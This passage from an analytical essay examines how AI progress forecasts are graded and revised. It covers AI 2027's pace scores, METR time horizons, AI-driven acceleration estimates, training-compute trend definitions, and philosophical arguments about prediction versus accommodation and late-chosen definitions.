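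Suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.2 and expects it to reach 1.4 a year later. New evidence then shows that it began at 1.0 and rose to 1.2. The pace is zero if growth is measured from the original estimate of 1.2, but 100% if it is measured from the revised 1.0, because uplift rose by the forecast 0.2. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked the uplift prediction as behind pace, which is right for someone who wants to know how much AI helps but understates how well the forecast predicted growth. They later acknowledged that "pace" described uplift less naturally than it did other metrics.

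The group also had to decide which curve to grade, because its published graph of coding time horizons contained an error. METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, grew at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve but 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures. Replacing the curve corrects the error, but readers in 2025 saw only the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast.

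In July the group added a note that the overall figure was now more like 75%, and in August it put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. By then it had also changed the sample. It had dropped its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, left out one about a Chinese company's compute for lack of data, and split uplift into public and internal estimates. Dropping expired predictions makes sense in a measure of current pace, but it also removed a bad miss. The group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached only 74.5%, from a starting point of 72%. Faster progress therefore can't explain all of the rise from 65%.

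### Three revisions of the forecast

The group's forecasts come from a separate model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025). Its forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the previous model's, largely because it was based on the assumption that AI would speed up research less before then.

The main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A more demanding one was the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Each revision in 2026 combined new data with a new way of measuring and a new threshold, milestone or condition.

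| Revision | New data | New instrument | New threshold, milestone or condition | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Gemini 3, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's version 1.1 | An Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one year, not three | Automated Coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Surveys of coding uplift, company revenue | Uplift and revenue alongside time horizons | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Automated Coder: mid-2028 to November 2027 |
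| November | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Overall speed-up caused by AI | Superhuman AI Researcher becomes the headline milestone | Superhuman AI Researcher: end of 2028 to 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) listed the reasons for its revision but not how much each contributed. Much of the revision may have come from a change in how METR measured time horizons. The authors had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo cut this to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. METR's own figure for models since 2023 was 5.4 months in version 1.0 of its measurements and 4.3 in version 1.1. The update also cited new models that had stayed on the fast trend and further analysis of older ones, but someone who only switched versions could have made almost the same change.

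Only Kokotajlo changed the threshold, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Assuming a constant doubling time gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Reaching three working years, at 2,000 hours each, takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old rate and 49 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the threshold to one year saves another six months. In this simple version, the new rate shortens the forecast about three times as much as the lower threshold does. The real model lets the doubling time shrink, so its dates come sooner.

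The definition of an Automated Coder stayed the same, but Kokotajlo changed his mind about which METR time horizon would correspond to it. Using a new model can be a reasonable basis for that change. But "impressiveness" has no unit, so nobody else can check the size of the adjustment. Opus 4.6 also affected the forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through the lower threshold.

Forecasters could accept Version 1.1 and still expect rapid growth to slow. The post *METR Time Horizons* put the new growth rate at about tenfold a year but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

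By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered time horizons alone a weak basis for their forecast. They explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, their favourite, extrapolates coding uplift.

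A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, doubles its excess over one every d months, and has to reach U, the wait is

months = d × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The value of u is very uncertain:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where it comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
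|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | About May 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. But Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The dates in the table span more than two and a half years, even though the formula, growth rate and threshold are unchanged.

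All three methods gave similar dates. This encouraged the authors, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the uncertain inputs for each method. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing. Lifland did look at the simple model's results before setting his uplift values. The three authors also still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

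The August update also redefined the forecasts to assume that development would go as fast as technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. Earlier documents had implied that the authors allowed for such delays, but some authors had assumed there would be none. The group made this change openly, before it had used a slowdown to excuse a missed forecast. Its older dates are harder to judge because the authors had not all been forecasting the same thing.

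### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision followed METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement METR could publish used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

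The frontier rule also affected this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the released models alone could be explained by one jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate, but argues that adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules this out. Including other companies' models lowers the speed-up to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

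METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for this guess were also redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

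Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. The figure follows from METR's numbers (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even under the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development.

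When an observation has a 4% chance under a model, either may be wrong, and the group mostly blamed the model. One of its new methods kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. This filter selects the futures with the most aggressive assumptions, so an overestimate of the speed-up would badly distort the date. With METR's 1.4-fold figure for all companies and the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be only 1.32-fold. When the group also required the simulated futures to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later. Its simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

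The group was open about all this. It published the results of each method, warned that its hurried analysis might contain errors, and explored why its model had failed. It also gave Kokotajlo's previous median for the new headline milestone, so readers could compare his old and new forecasts for the same milestone.

Critics mostly dispute how much of the acceleration came from AI. Cotra argued that to double overall progress, AI would have to speed up researchers' work far more than twofold. Training compute also drives progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so in a simple model their work would have to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, she estimated that the speedup needed by now was about tenfold, while Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of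 about 12 times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts those reports, which came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls. He calculated that even with a sevenfold uplift, Anthropic would sooner lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies an uplift of about 1.3, which excludes any gains from GPT-5.2 itself but is still far below 12.

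His other main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. He cites a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which experimental compute at twice its usual trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. This objection applies directly to the 80% estimate, and the published evidence doesn't settle whether it is correct.

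In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the group had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argued that people were making up for having ignored earlier signs. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra admitted a miss earlier than most forecasters have. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours, her median, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised that because growth might have sped up.

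In March, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too low. She also cited the model's results on the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

She may have conceded too much. If the week-long tasks in METR's November report mean a 50% horizon of 40 hours, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, while her March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The result would also fall right at the edge of her January range. This comparison is provisional, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and the year isn't over. But it shows why an old forecast should stay on record even after its author has disowned it.

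Cotra also questioned the metric. People usually split a project of several months into smaller pieces, so an AI that can reliably do two-week tasks might be able to manage much longer ones. A colleague suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. That would redefine the metric, but Cotra stated the original clearly enough in her January forecast that readers can tell the two apart.

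### Scorecards for many forecasts

The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Its writers have graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. They never edit a prediction's wording after publication, and they give a reason for every verdict.

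They are also strict about deadlines, because they think a prediction is only a forecast if it can be wrong about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this a miss in 2019 and kept that grade after chips became central to American export controls in 2022. Kurzweil might have called the prediction "essentially correct".

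Partial hits leave more room for judgement. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses, so the success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 45% if they count as half. The writers grade themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of partial hits. The predictions also have no probabilities attached, so a failed bold guess counts the same as a failed near-certainty.

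In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025, and the organisers decided the outcomes. Cotra came third. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Quantity | Latest value given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
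| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. They were probably more bullish about AI than nearly anyone else, so their low revenue forecast is evidence that enthusiasts don't always expect too much.

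Fixed questions and separate graders didn't remove every problem. The survey gave a revenue baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, so people who multiplied the baseline by an expected growth rate started too low. Tripling the correct figure still gives only $19.2 billion. Some people also forecast SWE-bench scores from a baseline of 55%, before the organisers added a newer result of 71.7%.

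Results also changed after grading. Epoch AI first compared the OSWorld forecast with a score of 66.3%, then updated the score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The RE-Bench result came from only five of the seven tasks. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion. OpenAI then removed the category from its framework, so the organisers could not score the question.

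### What the graders still decide

All these forecasters keep their old predictions public and admit to specific misses, and most publish enough detail for readers to recalculate the grade. That is a clear improvement on Kurzweil's report. Graders still have some discretion, mostly over which predictions to count and how to combine them, and they can have a good reason for a choice that also improves the score.

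*AI 2027* had predicted the result of an opinion survey on public attention to AI, and this prediction was its authors' biggest error. In August they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* objected that the authors mostly notice people who already react to AI news, so their impression was less reliable than the survey. The team agreed that, without other information, readers should trust the chosen metric over the authors' impressions.

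Earlier in the exchange, the team had mentioned a suggestion to leave public attention out of the pace calculation, because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. The commenter agreed that this was fair. Leaving it out would raise the measured pace and bring the group's forecast dates forward. The argument was just as good in April 2025, and it would have been much more convincing then, before anyone knew that the prediction would fail.

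## How much evidence is lost when the definition is chosen late

A forecaster may have a good reason to change a definition after seeing the data, as the *AI 2027* team would have had if it had dropped public attention from its measure of pace. The change still makes a later success less impressive. Basic probability theory gives a rough estimate of the reduction, which depends mainly on how many other definitions the forecaster could have used and how much their results differ.

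### From a ratio of nine to almost one

A successful forecast is evidence of skill only if an unskilled forecaster would probably have failed. Predicting that computers will improve, for example, shows little skill because anyone could do it. Choosing a trend's definition afterwards makes failure less likely, because a forecast that fails with one metric or starting year may succeed with another. This helps unskilled forecasters most, since skilled ones would usually have succeeded anyway. Success on a definition chosen late is therefore weaker evidence of skill.

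Bayes' rule puts a number on this:

odds of skill afterwards = odds of skill before × P(success if skilled) / P(success if lucky)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the success is no evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled forecaster's prediction has a 0.9 probability of fitting any given definition, and a lucky forecaster's has a 0.1 probability. If the forecaster fixed the definition in advance, the ratio is 9.

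Now suppose the forecaster can choose among k definitions once the data are in, and that fitting one has no bearing on fitting another. The lucky forecaster misses on all of them with probability 0.9^k, and the skilled one with probability 0.1^k. The ratio becomes

(1 − 0.1^k) / (1 − 0.9^k)

The last column of the table shows how confident a reader should be after the success that the forecaster was skilled, if the reader's initial confidence was 20%.

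| Definitions available | Lucky forecaster succeeds | Skilled forecaster succeeds | Likelihood ratio | Belief in skill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 | 69% |
| 2 | 19% | 99% | 5.2 | 57% |
| 5 | 41% | almost 100% | 2.4 | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | almost 100% | 1.5 | 28% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 1.1 | 22% |

An analyst can easily reach twenty definitions because the choices multiply. Two defensible options each for the metric, the frontier rule, the dating rule, the starting year and the form of the curve already give 32.

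These ratios apply to a reader who learns only that the forecast fitted some definition. A reader who also sees the result on the original definition can judge the forecaster much better. If the forecast succeeded on that definition, the ratio is 9 however many alternatives there were. If it missed on that definition but fitted at least one of 19 others, the probability of that outcome is about 0.1 for a skilled forecaster and 0.9 × (1 − 0.9^19), or 0.78, for a lucky one. A lucky forecaster is therefore nearly eight times as likely as a skilled one to produce this outcome, so it should count against the forecaster.

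The formula doesn't include the date when the definition was chosen. Someone who publishes 20 unrelated forecasts in advance and later mentions only the one that worked gets the same ratio of 1.1. Defining a term late loses no evidence if there was only one sensible way to define it.

### Definitions that mostly agree

Treating the definitions as independent exaggerates the loss of evidence. Real definitions of a trend share most of their data, so a forecast that fits one will often fit similar ones. If all 20 always agreed, the forecaster would gain nothing by choosing among them, and the ratio would stay at 9. If they fell into three independent groups, with perfect agreement inside each group, a forecast would fit at least one definition by luck 27% of the time, and the ratio would be 3.7.

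Researchers can roughly estimate how many definitions are effectively different by recalculating the trend under each one. Epoch AI's rules for frontier models range from the top five by training compute to the top twenty. These sixteen definitions are practically equivalent because the growth rate hardly changes between them. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* also found no statistically significant difference in growth between the top five, ten and fifteen, and very similar results for starting years from 2017 to 2019.

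Checks like these cover only the choices a researcher thinks to vary. Epoch's older frontier rule, which used standard deviations, gave much slower growth on the same data, and switching between the top five and the top twenty would not have revealed that.

### Training compute, from three months to ten

Estimates of training compute growth show which choices matter in practice. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, increasing more than 300,000-fold. It said that a two-year doubling time, as in Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves a different wording, with a doubling time of 3.5 months and a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months, which would have given a 12-fold increase.

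The chart behind the estimate, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, showed results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. OpenAI set no threshold for "a lot", which left room for judgement. It also listed some influential results that had used little compute, but left them out of the trend. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Its model used about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network at the start of the trend. On a line from AlexNet to the Transformer, compute would double every 14 or 15 months. Two points are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI was interested in the largest runs, but the choice of papers clearly mattered a great deal.

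Four years later, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* covered 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and reported doubling times for several periods and groups of models.

| Models counted | Period | Number of models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 3.4 months |
| All | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months |
| All | September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months |
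| All | 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 months |
| Large-scale only | September 2015 to December 2017 | 7 | 3.0 months |
| Large-scale only | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months |

Using twice as many models over almost the same period raised the doubling time only from 3.4 months to 3.7, and moving the start from 2012 to 2010 changed it even less. Extending the data to 2022 raised the doubling time to almost six months, and counting only the largest models raised it to about ten.

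Models released after December 2017 doubled their compute every 4.5 months when fitted separately, yet extending the end date to include them makes growth over the whole period slower than in either part. This can happen because the line for the earlier part ends at about 10^21 operations, pulled up by DeepMind's very large Go-playing systems, and the line for the later part starts at about 5 × 10^19. That twentyfold drop flattens a single line fitted to all the models.

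At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown more than 500-fold from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov cited in the 2022 paper. But OpenAI had written only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, which wasn't a firm forecast.

The 2022 paper's own frontier rule was also chosen late. The researchers first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then looked for a threshold that would select them automatically. They disclosed this and said they weren't confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular models. They also tried two lower thresholds, which gave doubling times of 10.7 and 11.6 months for 2016 to 2022 instead of 10.3. The estimate therefore depended heavily on the decision to treat the largest models as a separate trend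 and very little on the exact cut-off.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, provided a test. Starting from GPT-3, as Epoch did in its own check, a doubling time of 3.4 months predicts about 14 times as much compute as Epoch estimates for GPT-4. A doubling time of ten months predicts about a sixth of the estimate, and one of six months comes within 30% of it. The six-month rate was the most accurate, but in the 2022 paper it was the rate for models of all sizes. The ten-month rate was the one for the largest models, which included GPT-4, and it failed. Anyone who said "the 2022 trend held" would be choosing between two published rates after seeing the result.

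The published estimates cluster at roughly three to four months, five to six months, and ten months. If these counted as three independent definitions, a success on any one of them would have a likelihood ratio of 3.7, as in the earlier example.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate covers the top five language models by training compute, and its sample, starting date and frontier rule all differ from those of the earlier estimates. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months.

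### Forking paths

In *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", the psychologist Norbert Kerr described the habit of presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if the researcher had held it beforehand. This is more common than calculating 20 versions of a trend and publishing the best one, which few researchers do. Kerr warned that HARKing loses information about what didn't work. By his definition, an analyst may be HARKing if they call a new series by the old series' name, but not if they openly announce the new frontier rule.

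In *The garden of forking paths* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken showed that a similar problem can arise without concealment. They distinguish "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from running a single test chosen after seeing the data. In the second case, the researcher can truthfully deny having tried anything else, but different data would have led to a different test, which might also have produced a striking result. The likelihood calculation therefore also has to include the definitions the analyst would have used if the data had looked different.

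Gelman and Loken give the example of a study that linked men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. The American data showed no significant effect when the researchers used the same questions as in Denmark. The effect became significant after they removed two questions that they found worked poorly with Americans. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but point out that they depended on the data.

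Repairing a benchmark after seeing the results can also bias scores upward. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that models often failed, and it found tests that rejected correct solutions. Such an audit is unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because models tend to pass tasks with those tests. Fixing only the tests that reject correct solutions would raise scores, even if just as many tests accepted wrong ones.

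Gelman and Loken add that many possible comparisons would not be a huge problem where real effects are large, samples are large and measurement is good. Their point helps separate safe claims about training compute from doubtful ones. Compute for the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and no reasonable rule for defining the frontier would erase that growth. Even the longest estimated doubling time for large-scale models, 11.6 months, is about half that of Moore's law. OpenAI and the 2022 paper both report much slower growth before about 2010, with compute doubling roughly every two years. The claim that growth in training compute sped up and was then exponential is therefore much better supported than any particular doubling time.

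### Does the date itself matter?

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from data it predicted than from data it accommodated, meaning data already known when the theory was devised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down predictions for all 100 flips in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's last prediction far more, because guessing 99 flips by luck is so improbable that this person almost certainly has a reliable method.

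Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The two people then seem about equally believable, because anybody can see the pattern. By the same reasoning, describing a trend late loses little evidence if the data closely follow a simple curve, but more if the points are scattered and the curve has a bend that somebody had to search for.

Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. If the theorist designed her theory to fit the data, that is enough to explain the fit. If she didn't, a good fit is evidence that her methods aim reliably at the truth. The likelihood calculation follows the same reasoning, with a skilled forecaster in place of a good archer.

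Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the advantage of prediction to one particular danger. A theory that matches noisy data too closely has fitted the noise as well as the pattern, and will predict badly. Someone who already has all the data can easily make this mistake. One safeguard is a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict:

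log P(data given the best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

If readers can calculate this score for two rival theories, they learn nothing more from knowing which one came before the data. If they can't, successful prediction is useful evidence that the theorist didn't overfit.

Akaike's score is only a partial safeguard for trend claims. It can penalise a curve for having an extra bend, but it compares curves fitted to the same data. A new metric or frontier rule produces different data, so the score doesn't penalise the forecaster for choosing it. Readers have to account for that choice in some other way, and one of the few clues they have is when the definition was chosen.

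Other philosophers deny that the date matters in itself. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people trust hypotheses proposed in advance because there is usually some independent reason for proposing them, and that a lucky guess gains nothing from having come first. Colin Howson supported this view with the example of an urn containing an unknown share of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and uses the results to estimate the share. The estimate comes entirely from the data, and the data still support it very well.

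Howson's example applies to measuring past growth. Epoch's figure of fivefold growth a year since 2020 comes from the data it describes, and that doesn't make it a worse measurement. Evidence is lost when someone uses the same data to show that a forecaster was skilled or that the trend will continue.

John Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that the order of theory and evidence doesn't matter. He distinguishes a theory's core claim from any values the core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculated it from the pattern the light makes after passing through two slits. That pattern supports the calculated wavelength only if there is other evidence that light is a wave. A doubling time is the same kind of open value. Two data points are enough to set it, so only the remaining points can test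 whether growth was exponential.

Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, applies similar reasoning to Kerr's complaint. In his example, a researcher finds that students who eat an apple a day are in a better mood. She then discovers an existing theory that vitamin C improves mood, and evidence that apples contain plenty of it. Even if she misleads readers about when she thought of her hypothesis, they can judge how plausible it was without the new result, and then take the result into account. Kerr had considered this procedure but doubted that anyone who knew the result could judge without bias how plausible the hypothesis had been before. Rubin answers that readers can check published reasoning.

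Readers can assess a published argument on its merits, as Rubin says, but they also need to know how many other results would have come with an equally good argument. If the apples had made the students gloomier, the researcher might have explained it with a theory about sugar. Her paper would have looked just as well reasoned, and nothing in it would have shown that she could also have explained the opposite result.

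A late choice can be the better one. Mohseni argues in *HARKing* (which shares its main title with Kerr's article) that the effect on reliability depends on how likely the hypotheses were to be true to begin with. Suppose researchers use tests that detect 80% of true effects and wrongly report 5% of false ones. If one in ten of their hypotheses is true, 36% of their positive findings will be false, compared with 6% if half are true. Researchers who choose late may know more and therefore choose better hypotheses, or they may settle for implausible ones that happen to fit. Mohseni doesn't defend the practice, since it hides information from readers.

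*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) gives another reason why data that came before a theory can be better evidence for it. Someone who has already made a prediction has a motive to bias the results towards it, so data are less likely to have been manipulated to suit a theory if the theory was built to accommodate them. For trend forecasts, this is an argument for having someone other than the forecaster collect the data. Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions illustrates the risk.

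Many critics of prediction's special status accept a weaker thesis, that successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as independent reasons or the absence of overfitting, so the two sides are closer than they seem. A reader who knew every definition the forecaster might have used, and the result under each, would learn little from knowing when the definition was chosen. Readers of a trend chart rarely have that information, so the date is useful to them.

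### Rescues, good and bad

A late redefinition often saves a general claim from a particular failure. Karl Popper called such a rescue ad hoc if it explains the failure but can't be tested independently. For example, the phlogiston theory held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, the theory's defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This fit the measurements but conflicted with what else people knew about weight.

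An idea proposed to rescue a theory can still turn out to be right. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, to explain energy that seemed to go missing in some radioactive decays. The proposal looked ad hoc, and Pauli worried that nobody would ever detect the particle, but physicists did in 1956.

Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when the data don't fit. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away the latest failure.

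Many technology "laws" have what Lakatos called a hard core and a protective belt. The hard core is the claim that some technology improves exponentially, and the belt consists of the metric, frontier rule and period. Moore's 1975 revision was progressive in Lakatos's sense, because Moore predicted a slowdown that came, though sooner than he expected. Kurzweil predicted nothing new when he replied that razors aren't yet an information technology.

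### When the measure has to change

Forecasters should still be able to change a definition, because a ban on changes would make measurement much worse. A forecast of MMLU scores can't register progress once every leading model scores above 90%. Sometimes the original data are wrong. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers tested Einstein's prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. Two sets of results supported him and a third didn't. The astronomers discarded the third because they concluded that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends this as a sound use of evidence, although historians still argue about how strong the case against the mirror was. A ban on late changes would have forced the astronomers to keep data they had good reason to distrust.

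Government statisticians face the problem all the time, because the economy keeps changing while they measure it. A consumer price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods, and a basket from 1990 would contain no smartphones. Statisticians therefore update the basket, and calculate the index with both the old and the new one for at least one shared period. They then join the two series by scaling:

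linked index = new index × (old index in the shared period / new index in the shared period)

Suppose the old index stands at 120 in the shared year and the new one starts at 100. If the new index rises to 110 the next year, the linked index is 110 × 120/100, or 132. Prices rose by 10% on either scale. Statisticians also "rebase" an index by choosing a new year to equal 100, which changes every number in the series but leaves its growth rates the same.

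A link of this kind removes the jump where the old and new series join. Checking whether the two baskets would have grown at the same rate in other years requires a longer overlap. Before the United States switched to a redesigned unemployment survey in January 1994, officials ran the new version alongside the old one for about a year and a half. The splice in METR's long-run AI trend can't show whether the old and new measures would have grown at the same rate, because METR never ran the three oldest models on the new tasks.

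Economic data also come in successive versions, called vintages. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes three estimates of each quarter's economic growth, about a month apart, and revises them again in later years. A forecast of 2% growth could be right by the first estimate and wrong by the last. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis therefore keeps an archive called ALFRED, where anyone can look up a series as it stood on a past date. The Philadelphia Fed, which runs a long-standing survey of forecasters, measures their errors against several vintages. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs the same treatment, because a model's score can change months after the model's release.

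Revising definitions on a regular schedule also helps. An agency that announces a revision for next September commits itself before it knows whether the revision will raise or lower the figures. It can no longer revise only when the result is disappointing, which removes many of the choices that could otherwise depend on the data.

The likelihood calculation and these practices suggest four tests of whether a change to a trend claim is legitimate. One is whether the reason for the change is independent of the result, so that the analyst would have made the same change if it had moved the trend the other way. METR's correction of its curve fitting passes easily, because it made recent models look weaker. Epoch gave two reasons for its new frontier rule. The rule's lower sensitivity to outliers would hold whatever the growth rate turned out to be. Its closer match to what people think of as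 frontier models is a weaker reason, because people formed that impression by watching the same models.

Readers can also check whether the analyst reports the old and new series over a shared period long enough to compare their growth. Epoch did this when it changed its frontier rule, so readers can see that the faster growth came from the new rule and not from a change in the world.

Analysts should also keep scoring past forecasts on their original terms, because readers need those results to use the original likelihood ratio. Epoch AI did this in 2024 for notable models, a broad group that includes highly cited, record-setting and widely used ones. In 2022 it had estimated that their training compute grew 4.4-fold a year. It found the same rate in models released since then and concluded that the trend had held. But the 90% interval for the newer models ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold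 a year, or from a doubling every 20 months to one every 3.4 months. Almost any plausible rate would have been consistent with the newer data, including OpenAI's 2018 estimate.

Readers can't tell from the 2024 update's figures whether the claim of a ten-month doubling for the largest models held after 2022. The claim covered only models since late 2015, but the update gave growth under the old frontier rule for the whole period from 2010. The GPT-4 comparison suggests that the claim didn't hold after 2022.

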